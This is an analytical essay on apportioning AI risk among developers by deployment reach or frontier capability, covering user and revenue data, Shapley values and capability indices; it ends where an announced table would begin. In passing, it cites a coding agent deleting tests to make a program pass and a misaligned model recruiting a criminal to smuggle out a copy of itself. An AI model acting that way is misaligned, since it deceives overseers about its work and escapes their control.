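# Deployment reach and frontier capability as bases for apportioning AI risk among developers

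## What a share of AI risk is, and two ways to divide it

A developer's *risk share* is the fraction of the total expected harm from AI that an analyst assigns to that developer. A regulator might use it to set a levy, or an insurer to price a policy. Nobody can observe it directly, so people assign risk in proportion to something they can measure, called the *basis*. One candidate is *deployment reach*, or how widely people and organisations use a developer's models. It covers users, revenue and *integration*, the degree to which other organisations' important systems depend on the models. The other is *frontier capability*, or what a developer's most capable model can do, whether or not the developer has released it.

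Harbour and Summit are two invented developers. Harbour has a billion users and a good model, though not a leading one. Summit has the strongest model in the world and lets forty organisations use it. If each organisation puts 2,000 people on the model, Summit has 80,000 users, about 0.008 percent of the two developers' combined total. Dividing the risk by number of users would assign Summit almost none of it, while ranking the developers by capability would put Summit first. Both answers are plausible, and the figures alone are not enough to choose between them.

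### Expected harm and its stand-ins

Safety engineers generally define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that this definition appears in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis of many international product-safety standards. The EU's AI Act also uses it, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. Anyone who wants to add risks together will usually multiply probability by severity to get *expected harm*, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten expected deaths. For a whole developer, the analyst lists the scenarios, multiplies the likelihood of each by its consequences, and sums the results. This method treats that one-in-a-thousand disaster as equal to the certain loss of ten lives, so someone who is especially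 averse to catastrophes will want to give the severe scenarios extra weight.

Write Hᵢ for the expected harm from developer i. Its risk share is then

sᵢ = Hᵢ / (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ)

and the shares of all n developers add up to one by construction.

Nobody has values for the Hᵢ. Developers do not publish them, and their safety documents contain little from which to work them out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades those documents, gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework zero on the item for a fully quantitative risk tolerance. The framework describes severe harm as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but assigns no probability to any specific risk.

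So the analyst substitutes a basis b and gives developer i the share bᵢ / (b₁ + … + bₙ). This matches the true share for every developer only if expected harm is proportional to the basis, meaning Hᵢ = k × bᵢ with the same k for all of them. It is not enough for harm to tend to rise with the basis. If Summit causes twice as much expected harm per unit of the basis as Harbour does, the ratio between their shares is wrong by a factor of two.

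The expected harm from a model is its *hazard* multiplied by how much it is used. Hazard here means the expected harm from one unit of the model's use or operation, such as a conversation, a year of one person's use, or an hour of work by an AI agent. This definition makes the arithmetic easier, but it is narrower than the usual one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe, follows safety engineering and uses "hazard" for any potential source of harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses it for any event or activity that could cause harm.

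Deployment reach, measured in units of use, gives the right shares if every developer's models have the same hazard. Frontier capability gives the right shares if hazard multiplied by use is exactly proportional to the capability score, which is a stranger assumption. Harbour has 12,500 times as many users as Summit, so a year of one person's use of Summit's model would need to carry 12,500 times the expected harm of a year on Harbour's for the two developers to have equal shares of the risk. That ratio is absurd for help with homework, but it may be too low for help with a dangerous pathogen, since Harbour's model might be of no use at all there.

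### What speaks for each basis

The case for reach starts from the fact that a model can cause harm only if someone runs it. Each additional user or system that depends on the model is another place where something can go wrong. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which draws on an international scientific review for this point, systemic risks come with the widespread deployment of models and do not stem only from the models' capabilities.

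*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives a formula for estimating how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computation used to train the model by two factors between zero and one, autonomy and reach. Reach is the portion of downstream systems and users that the model could affect, scaled so that the most widely deployed model scores one. If a model's reach is zero, its estimated damage is also zero, however capable it is.

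Mehta does not quite accept that result. Reach can grow quickly once someone connects a model to other systems, so the proposal sets a small minimum for the reach factor of any model above a capability threshold. Mehta also notes that *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own models for its own work, such as research and coding, often comes before any outside release and involves the most capable versions. Summit itself could be the heaviest user of its model, so its forty customers may be a poor guide to how much contact the model has with the world.

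The case for capability is that the worst harms need abilities that few models have. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe how Google DeepMind applies this. The company tests whether a model has the capabilities that severe misuse would require, and if the model lacks them, it concludes that such misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are necessary. On this reasoning the hazard of a middling model, for that kind of harm, is zero, and a billion times zero is zero. (A billion times something merely very small is another matter, and a good part of the disagreement between the two bases comes down to which of these describes a model like Harbour's.)

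Developers' own rules also emphasize capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie extra safeguards to capability levels. Anthropic, for instance, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. These rules are decent evidence that the people closest to the models believe in thresholds, but weak evidence for dividing risk in proportion to capability. A threshold marks where a developer starts to worry and doesn't indicate how much harm to expect above or below it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that evaluators have to judge several aspects of capability in the context of deployment, which makes reach relevant too.

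The California report supports both sides. Besides its remark about widespread deployment, it links AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control to increasing capabilities. The two points are consistent because they concern different harms.

### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

The usual way to sort the harms goes back to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, analysts mostly divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that this division directs attention to the last step before a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and they added a third class for what happens earlier.

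*Misuse risk* is the risk that people deliberately use a model to cause harm, such as a criminal generating fake audio for a phishing attack. *Accident risk*, in the 2019 essay, covers harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. *Structural risk* arises from how AI changes the systems and incentives around it, and doesn't require a single bad actor or a rogue model. The essay's main example is nuclear deterrence. Suppose AI makes surveillance data much easier to process, so that a state can track a rival's previously hidden missile submarines. The rival fears it could lose its ability to retaliate, which gives it a reason to escalate early in a crisis. A war could then start even though nobody misused the AI and the software worked as designed, and the war itself might not involve AI.

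In this scheme, accidents include *misalignment risk*, the risk that a model itself pursues ends or takes actions its developer and users did not intend. A coding agent that deletes a program's tests when its user asks it to make the program pass them is behaving in an unintended way, just as the car is, though "accident" is an odd word for it. Shah and colleagues, including Dafoe, later split accidents into misalignment, where the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does not know that harm will follow. For example, an agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

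The wider definition of misalignment risk above does not depend on what the model knew, so it includes some of these mistakes and leaves others as borderline cases. An analyst who counts everyday harms has to decide how to classify those cases, but one concerned with catastrophes can leave them unresolved if Shah and colleagues are right that severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

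The classes also overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a misaligned model that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a real case, in which an Uber test car killed a person in 2018. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. The death could be classed as either an accident or a structural harm. An analyst who computes shares for each kind of risk and then adds them up must therefore count such a case in only one class or split it between them, and state which method was used.

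### Proportional and marginal shares

Zwetsloot and Dafoe base their account of structural risk on the assumption that, in many situations, the level of risk would stay about the same if any one party behaved differently. In such situations, it is unclear what it means to assign a developer a tenth of a risk that would be about as large without that developer.

The shares so far have been *proportional*. They divide up the harm according to whose models it runs through, or according to a basis that stands in for this, and they always add up to one. A developer's *marginal contribution* is how far total risk would fall if that developer's models were gone and everything else had adjusted. Suppose a scammer can use either Harbour's model or a rival's. If one disappears, the scammer carries on with the other. Because the scammer can switch, each developer's marginal contribution to the scams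 is close to zero, and so is the sum of the two, even though the scams do real harm.

Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* (2019) gives a starker version. Ten people each replicate and release GPT-2, an early language model, and any one release is enough to cause the full damage of ten million units. Without any one person, the other nine would still cause all of it, so each person's marginal contribution is zero. The contributions can't be scaled up to add to one, because they are all zero.

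Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the whole risk. Epidemiologists compute the proportion of a disease that would go away if people stopped smoking, then do the same for inactivity and for poor diet, and the proportions can total more than 100 percent. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains that some cases of heart disease need a combination of causes and are counted under each of them. Similarly, a cyberattack that needed one developer's model to find the flaw and another's to write the deceptive email would count in full against both developers.

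*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns against comparing a new model with every model already available. Many of those models lack safeguards, so the comparison makes progressively more dangerous models look acceptable. In a crowded market, every developer could truthfully claim that removing it would change very little.

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician, devised a way around the adding-up problem in 1953. Developers are added one at a time, and each is assigned the increase in total risk that occurs when it is added. A developer's *Shapley value* is the average of those increases over every possible order. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In the GPT-2 case, whoever comes first adds all ten million units of damage, and the other nine people add none.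 Each person comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets a share of one million, and the shares add up to the ten million units of damage.

The rule has a good claim to be the fair one. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses it to divide a group's blame among its members, and cites an earlier proof that it is the only rule that meets three conditions. The portions add up to the whole, interchangeable members get equal portions, and a member's portion does not fall from one situation to another if its marginal contributions rise.

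In *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, use the Shapley value to divide the risk of a financial crisis among banks, a problem somewhat like dividing AI risk among developers. They distinguish two uses of the value that are easy to confuse. The first measures how much a bank adds to the likelihood and severity of crises, and suits rules meant to limit the bank's impact. The second takes the crises as given and measures the bank's expected share of the losses, which is the right figure for an insurance premium.

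They also prove that if two banks differ only in size, the larger one's share of the risk is more than proportional to its size. The theorem concerns average losses in the worst cases. Expected losses add, so a bank twice the size would have exactly twice the share of those. But an analyst who cares mostly about catastrophes may not be able to assume that a developer with twice the use and the same hazard has twice the share of the risk.

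The Shapley value requires an estimate of total risk for every possible set of developers. For ten developers, that means 1,024 sets, nearly all of which have never existed. Proportional shares are appealing mainly because they need only one figure per developer. The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a party. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity that reminds people to get vaccinated receives credit for 250,000 vaccinations when the government counts as a single body, but for about 45,000 when the government counts as ten agencies, each of them necessary. A developer's share of AI risk would similarly depend on whether the developer and the cloud company that runs its models count as one party or two.

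## Measuring deployment reach by users, revenue and integration

Measures of deployment reach disagree even for the two companies with the best data. OpenAI has about four and a half times as many users as Anthropic, but Anthropic took in about 1.7 times as much revenue as OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. An analyst who apportions risk by reach alone still has to choose a measure, and that choice can reverse the order of the two companies.

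The idea that deployment needs its own measurements goes back at least to 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues listed deployment variables in a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. Figures have since become available for some aspects of deployment, and they are much better for users and revenue than for integration.

### Users

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimates that OpenAI's ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the AI assistant market in late May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 percent, according to the journalist Kumail Shah (2026) in *ChatGPT loses majority market share for first time as rivals grow*. The corresponding monthly user counts were more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, according to The American Bazaar.

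Sensor Tower (2026) calls this measure "True Audience", which it describes as unique users across mobile app and web. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and later on a laptop should therefore count once. The shares appear to add up to 100 percent, so someone who uses both ChatGPT and Claude seems to count twice, once for each. The numbers are estimates from a sample. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Sensor Tower says it tracks 5 million consumers globally.

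The data give little more than an upper limit for the smaller assistants. Kumail Shah's article puts their combined share at about 5 percent, which can't be right because the three leaders' shares leave 15.6 percent for the rest. The American Bazaar puts Grok, Perplexity, DeepSeek and Meta AI at less than 5 percent, which fits if the limit applies to each assistant separately. Five percent would be about 120 million users.

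| Developer (assistant) | Monthly users, May 2026 | Share of users, late May 2026 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | over 1.1 billion | 46.4% | about $10 billion, unconfirmed |
| Google (Gemini) | 662 million | 27.7% | – |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 245 million | 10.3% | $16.96 billion |
| xAI (Grok) | – | under 5% | – |
| Meta (Meta AI) | – | under 5% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | under 5% | – |

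*A dash marks a figure that none of the sources cited here gives. The revenue figures come from the filings and press reports discussed below.*

OpenAI's own newer figures count weekly users. It reported 900 million in February. In November it told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5 percent of weekly users, pay for ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies roughly 1.2 billion weekly users for the quarter that ended in September. A person who opens ChatGPT once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one in four weekly counts. Dividing OpenAI's weekly users by a rival's monthly users would therefore understate OpenAI's lead.

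The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made the newest comparison of the assistants in October. According to NDTV Profit's account of it, *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger*, ChatGPT has more than a billion monthly users on mobile alone, and Claude is the third most visited AI service on the web, with nearly a billion visits a month. These two figures can't be used in a ratio because one counts users and the other counts visits. The firm also estimates that ChatGPT has about three times as many paying consumers in the United States as either Claude or Gemini, a narrower lead than 4.5 to 1, though only 4.5 percent of American consumers paid for any of the three in August.

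A smaller developer's share of users depends heavily on who counts them and how. *New Data* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports figures from Apptopia, another analytics firm, for daily users of mobile apps in the United States in January 2026: ChatGPT had 45.3 percent, Gemini 25.1 percent and Grok 15.2 percent. Grok's share is at least three times its share in Sensor Tower's May data. Some of the gap may be real change between January and May, but most of it probably comes from counting one country instead of many, daily instead of monthly users, and apps without websites. An analyst could therefore make xAI's share of the risk look large or small by choosing which data to use.

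The rank of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also depends on the measure used. Sensor Tower reports that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. This suggests that people spent more time in DeepSeek's app than in Claude's, although Claude had far more users across apps and the web. Estimates of app use are also weak for China, where people mostly download apps from stores other than Apple's and Google's.

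Time is arguably closer than a head count to what the analyst wants, because some people use a model far more than others. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, gives Sensor Tower's averages: about 215 minutes per user per month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these by the monthly users gives roughly 237 billion minutes for ChatGPT, 66 billion for Gemini and 29 billion for Claude. ChatGPT's lead over Claude grows from 4.5 to 1 to about 8 to 1. (The averages and the user numbers may not cover exactly the same months or devices, so the 8 is rough.)

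Even minutes of use leave out a great deal. If a bank builds a customer assistant on Claude, its customers use Claude without opening Anthropic's app or website, so none of these figures include them. The figures also miss the work a coding agent does overnight, when nobody is at the keyboard and at most one person is responsible for it. Both kinds of use are common among businesses, which are Anthropic's main customers, so user counts probably understate Anthropic's reach more than OpenAI's.

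### Revenue

Revenue reflects much of this business use, because companies pay for it. It is also the only measure of reach that a developer may be legally required to disclose. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. A company must submit this document to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. According to Financial Express, the filing reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier.

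Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for a third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion. An amended filing on 2 November replaced this with $16.96 billion, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Anthropic (2026) announced that the Commission had declared the registration effective on 18 November. This allowed the sale to go ahead, but the Commission does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus.

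Nothing comparable exists for OpenAI. Its 2026 IPO filing was confidential, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided*, and it has since put off any listing until 2027. Its revenue figures therefore come from leaks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* attributes the third-quarter figure to an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and OpenAI declined to comment.

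Reports have varied more on OpenAI's *run rate*, which is the revenue of a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a year. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. But iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on the November investor call, says OpenAI had told investors in September that the figure was about $50 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it was still about that in November. The lower figure fits better with a $10 billion quarter, which comes to $40 billion over a year. A fast-growing company's revenue in its latest month should be somewhat above its quarterly average, but a run rate of $70 billion would require September's to have been far above it.

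Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. A comparison in early October using Mills's figure would have shown Anthropic and OpenAI almost exactly level. On the later figures, Anthropic is ahead by about 1.7 to 1 on quarterly revenue, or 1.4 to 1 if OpenAI's $50 billion run rate is used instead of its quarterly revenue. If the two companies were the only developers, Anthropic's share of the risk would be 18 percent by users and 63 percent by quarterly revenue.

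Most of this very large difference comes from how the two companies sell. If 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, more than a billion do not. They bring in some advertising revenue, which OpenAI said in August was on course for $1 billion a year, but that is only about 2 percent of the company's revenue run rate. Anthropic mostly charges by consumption, so a business that runs ten times as much work through Claude pays roughly ten times as much. Revenue is therefore close to a measure of how much work the models do for paying customers, but it leaves out almost everyone who uses ChatGPT for free, even though people can also use the free version for help with fraud.

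Part of Anthropic's lead may come from accounting. According to iXBT, Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If that proportion held in the third quarter, those sales came to about $8.1 billion. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of each sale (a hypothetical figure, since the real terms may differ between partners), counting only the remainder would lower Anthropic's quarterly revenue to about $15.3 billion and its lead over OpenAI to about 1.5 to 1. The cloud companies would have to keep about 85 percent to eliminate the lead, which is hard to believe. OpenAI's revenue should also rise a little if it counted the full value of its cloud sales. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than the reported one, but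 accounting alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

A more basic problem is that revenue depends on price. If a developer halves its prices and its customers go on doing the same work, its revenue halves but its risk stays the same. This already matters, since the Straits Times report credits OpenAI's recent momentum partly to aggressive price cuts. Price cuts also tend to bring in new users and new uses, so a developer's share of total revenue could fall while its contribution to the risk rises.

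Revenue can also come from use that nobody much wanted. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports an AI consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The account is second-hand and the client is unnamed, but if it is true and the month fell in the second quarter of 2026, the mistake made up about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue. For some harms, this spending should still count, because an agent running by accident can do damage too, but it doesn't show how much the client relied on Claude.

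Neither total revenue nor AI subscription revenue is a sensible basis for apportioning risk to Google and Meta. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so using total revenue would give them a share of AI risk in proportion to their advertising sales. Using only subscriptions would leave out models that work inside free services. A fair split would require deciding how much advertising revenue to credit to AI models, which would need internal data on which services run on which models.

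### Integration

The third measure, integration, is supposed to capture dependence. Two developers with equal revenue could differ greatly in how much would break if their models stopped working or began to behave badly. Anthropic's filing has the most detailed relevant figures, but they all measure spending.

As of 30 September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each generated at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them had generated at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. The customers above $100,000 included more than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, and more than 30 percent of the Global 2000, a similar worldwide list.

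The first number uses a new definition, so comparisons with older announcements need care. Anthropic (2025) defined "large accounts" as those with more than $100,000 in run-rate revenue, whereas the filing uses revenue received over twelve months. A company that signs up in September and spends $9,000 that month has a run rate of $108,000, so it is a large account under the old definition, but the $9,000 it has generated is far below the threshold under the new one.

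Customers above the $100,000 line are also a small minority. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it served over 300,000 businesses. If about 950 of them had generated $100,000 by the end of that month, they made up roughly one in 300. The number of such customers then grew about twelvefold in a year, while Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months grew about thirteenfold. Because the two grew at similar rates, counting these customers probably adds little information beyond revenue.

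The filing also reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, though none of them exceeded 10 percent. This concentration reflects Anthropic's dependence on its customers, whereas an analyst of risk needs to know how badly those customers would be affected if they lost access to Claude. A large buyer might be a software company that has built its whole product on the model, or one whose programmers like Claude but could quickly switch to a competitor.

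At a Fortune 500 company, many employees cost more than $100,000 a year. A manufacturer could spend that much on a model that helps its marketing department draft text, and nothing important would stop if the service went down. A hospital might pay a supplier $20,000 a year for software that uses a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. Patients could be hurt if those checks failed, but the hospital would fall below the $100,000 threshold and might not even appear as a customer of the developer.

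There is some evidence that companies can spend heavily on a model without depending on it heavily. Mint describes companies that let more and more employees experiment with AI, struggled with the cost, and realised that they didn't always need the most advanced models. Many now use several models and have moved some tasks to cheaper ones from China. A firm that has moved work between models can do that work without any particular one. The Axios report cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. Low savings make it harder to argue that a company spending heavily on a model must rely on it heavily, though they don't prove low dependence.

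Other figures in the filing are weak evidence of deeper use. In the third quarter, more than half of the customers above $100,000 used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications, up from about 30 percent at the end of 2025. A customer that uses a model in several places probably has more to replace if it leaves. Anthropic also reported *net revenue retention* of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year before. The increase could come from customers building models into essential processes, but it could equally come from many employees trying out a coding tool at their company's expense.

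Measuring integration requires examining particular systems to find out whether work would stop, slow down or return to people who still know how to do it if the model became unavailable. It also requires finding out how long switching to another model would take and whether the backup runs on the same model. No developer's customer figures provide this information. Bank supervisors have built indicators for a similar problem, measuring the connections between banks.

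Outages might offer evidence of customers' dependence on a model that is easier to collect. According to Mint, demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was so strong in the spring of 2026 that the company faced frequent outages. A record of which customers' systems stopped during those outages, and for how long, would measure integration better than the number of customers above any spending threshold. But it would cover only cases where a model is unavailable. A model that stays up and gives bad answers to ten thousand companies at once could do more harm, and the record wouldn't show how many of them would notice.

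OpenAI has released less detail than Anthropic. iXBT reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said business customers already provide most of the company's revenue. If so, the popular view of OpenAI as a consumer company and Anthropic as a business supplier is too simple, and analysts should not assume that Anthropic leads on integration just because it has published more numbers about it.

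### Errors to check for

Adding up each assistant's users counts people who use several assistants more than once. Kantrowitz reports Apptopia data in which the proportion of chatbot users who used more than one app rose from 5 to 20 percent over the two years to the end of 2025. If 80 of 100 people use one assistant and 20 use two, the user counts add up to 120. An assistant that 60 of them use reaches 60 percent of the people but has 50 percent of the total. Shares of risk have to add up to one, so the 50 percent figure is the suitable one, but it treats someone who tries an assistant once a month the same as someone who uses it all day. Measuring each person's use by time or number of requests would be fairer, if the data existed for every developer.

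Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer Anthropic's models through their cloud platforms, and all three also develop their own. If a business uses Claude through Google's cloud, its spending could be counted in both Anthropic's revenue and Google's AI sales. The simplest rule is to count each use once and assign it to the model's developer. This rule may be difficult to apply because a cloud company's published revenue need not show which models its customers chose. The problem is growing, as cloud marketplaces' share of Anthropic's revenue rose from 11 percent in 2023 to close to half by 2025.

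Huang attributes Gemini's growth partly to its integration into Android, Google's operating system for phones. NDTV Profit adds that Gemini subscriptions rose after Google moved people already paying for another plan onto its AI plan. Some of them may never have used the model, so subscriber numbers may overstate Gemini's reach.

Bundling can also lead to an undercount. Meta puts its assistant inside WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, so a count of visitors to a separate Meta AI app or website would miss the people who encounter it in those apps. An older edition of the Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ranking deliberately left out products such as Canva and Notion because they had added AI features to existing products. Whether to count people who encounter AI inside another product depends partly on the harm. Someone planning a fraud has to ask the assistant for help, while a false summary at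 the top of a page can mislead a reader who never wanted a summary.

A developer releases an *open-weight* model by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer may then receive no payment and not know how many people use it. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies release models this way, and Mint describes American companies turning to these models for cheaper work. If risk is apportioned by revenue, a company that runs such a model on its own machines adds nothing to the developer's share. User counts also miss this use, because they cover only the developer's own app and website.

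The size of the gap is unknown, but its effect on the shares is easy to calculate. Suppose that open-weight models account for a fifth of all use and that the published shares leave them out entirely. Every published share is then too high by a quarter, so ChatGPT's 46.4 percent should be about 37 percent, and Claude's 10.3 percent about 8. The ratio between ChatGPT and Claude stays at 4.5 to 1. The gap therefore doesn't affect a comparison of those two, but it does matter for dividing a levy among all developers. If it were ignored, companies that sell their models would pay for harm done with models that others give away. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data, because one download may serve a whole company for a year while another is never used.

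According to Anthropic's amended filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. This large-scale internal deployment has almost no effect on Anthropic's share by users, revenue or integration, because it involves at most a few thousand people at a company of about 5,300 employees, brings in no revenue and has no outside customers.

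## Turning a model's capability into a share of risk

Unlike reach, frontier capability covers models that a developer uses only internally. But capability is measured as a score, and converting that score into a share of risk requires an assumption that nobody has tested.

### Why companies use capability as a proxy

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ask what a company should measure before deciding whether to train or release a model. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure but only loosely related to harm. Capability is more closely related to harm, because many useful abilities can also be misused. A model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, so Koessler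 and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

In principle they prefer *risk thresholds*, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Because limits like this can use the same units for different dangers, a company could hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to one standard. That is hard when one threshold describes hacking skill and another describes knowledge of pathogens.

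Even so, they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and with what means. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a motive to estimate low, and estimation is subjective enough to allow this. The results of capability tests are much less uncertain.

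Practice seems to have changed little since then. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still describes companies that specify the point at which a model's cyber capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Researchers have begun to model AI-enabled cyberattacks quantitatively, but the companies' thresholds are still mostly about capability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that such thresholds still contain an implicit judgement about tolerable risk.

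These are good reasons to use capability to decide when a company should add safeguards. Dividing up risk also requires knowing how many times more dangerous one model is than another, which a capability threshold doesn't show.

### What the scores measure

The broadest measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from several dozen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). One benchmark is not enough, because developers rank differently on different tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding test in November 2026 and lost to it on a test of business workflows.

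The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The score that a model should get on a benchmark then follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Models that have taken several benchmarks tie those benchmarks together, so Epoch can compare two models that have few tests in common. (Google DeepMind, one of the developers Epoch ranks, funded the paper that sets out the method.)

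Only the difference between C and D matters in this formula. If someone added 20 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, all the expected scores would stay the same, so test data can't determine where zero is. Epoch AI therefore chose the scale, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A ten-point gap should mean the same anywhere on the scale, but Epoch describes absolute values as meaningless on their own.

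METR, an independent evaluator, uses a different measure, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It suits questions about agents because a model that can finish a two-day job alone can do more damage in a single run than one that can manage only ten minutes' work. The measure also has a true zero, so a sixteen-hour horizon is twice as long as an eight-hour one.

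Time horizon no longer distinguishes the top models from one another. According to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI trends, the leading model had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure a model's horizon, testers need tasks that it fails about half the time. Once the model passes most of the longest tasks, the estimate is largely extrapolation. Time horizon can still distinguish a leading model from one that is two years old.

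To assess the risk of one kind of attack, an analyst needs a test of the relevant capability. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale as its general index. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well at maths as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. An insurer covering cyberattacks should therefore start from the cyber score. For pathogens, neither the cyber score nor the general one is much use, and the analyst needs tests of biological work. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score and still be very capable in its own field.

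Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch's cyber index in April 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two to three months ahead, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki's summary of an Epoch article. The 90 percent interval for Mythos Preview ran from three to thirteen months. The article separates two cyber skills, finding a weakness in software and turning a known weakness into a break-in, and a real attack needs both. The public evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward is much clearer for break-ins than for finding weaknesses.

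### From a score to a share

Suppose that the best models of three developers score 167, 165 and 160 on the general index. Dividing each score by the total gives shares of 33.9, 33.5 and 32.5 percent. If Epoch had set the index's zero 150 points higher, the scores would be 17, 15 and 10, and the shares 40, 36 and 24 percent. The shares would change even though the models had not, so neither set of shares is meaningful.

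Differences between scores do mean something, so a conversion should use only those. A simple one assumes that hazard per unit of use doubles every d points:

weight = 2^((score − top score) / d)

A developer's share is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. The leader has a weight of 1, and a developer d points behind it has a weight of 0.5. With d = 5, the three shares are 47, 35 and 18 percent. With d = 1, they are 79.5, 19.9 and 0.6 percent. The weights measure hazard, so these are shares of risk only if the developers' models do equal amounts of work.

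Nobody has measured d. The table shows how much each developer's share of risk depends on it, using Epoch AI's scores for the best model each of eight developers had released by 2 August 2026.

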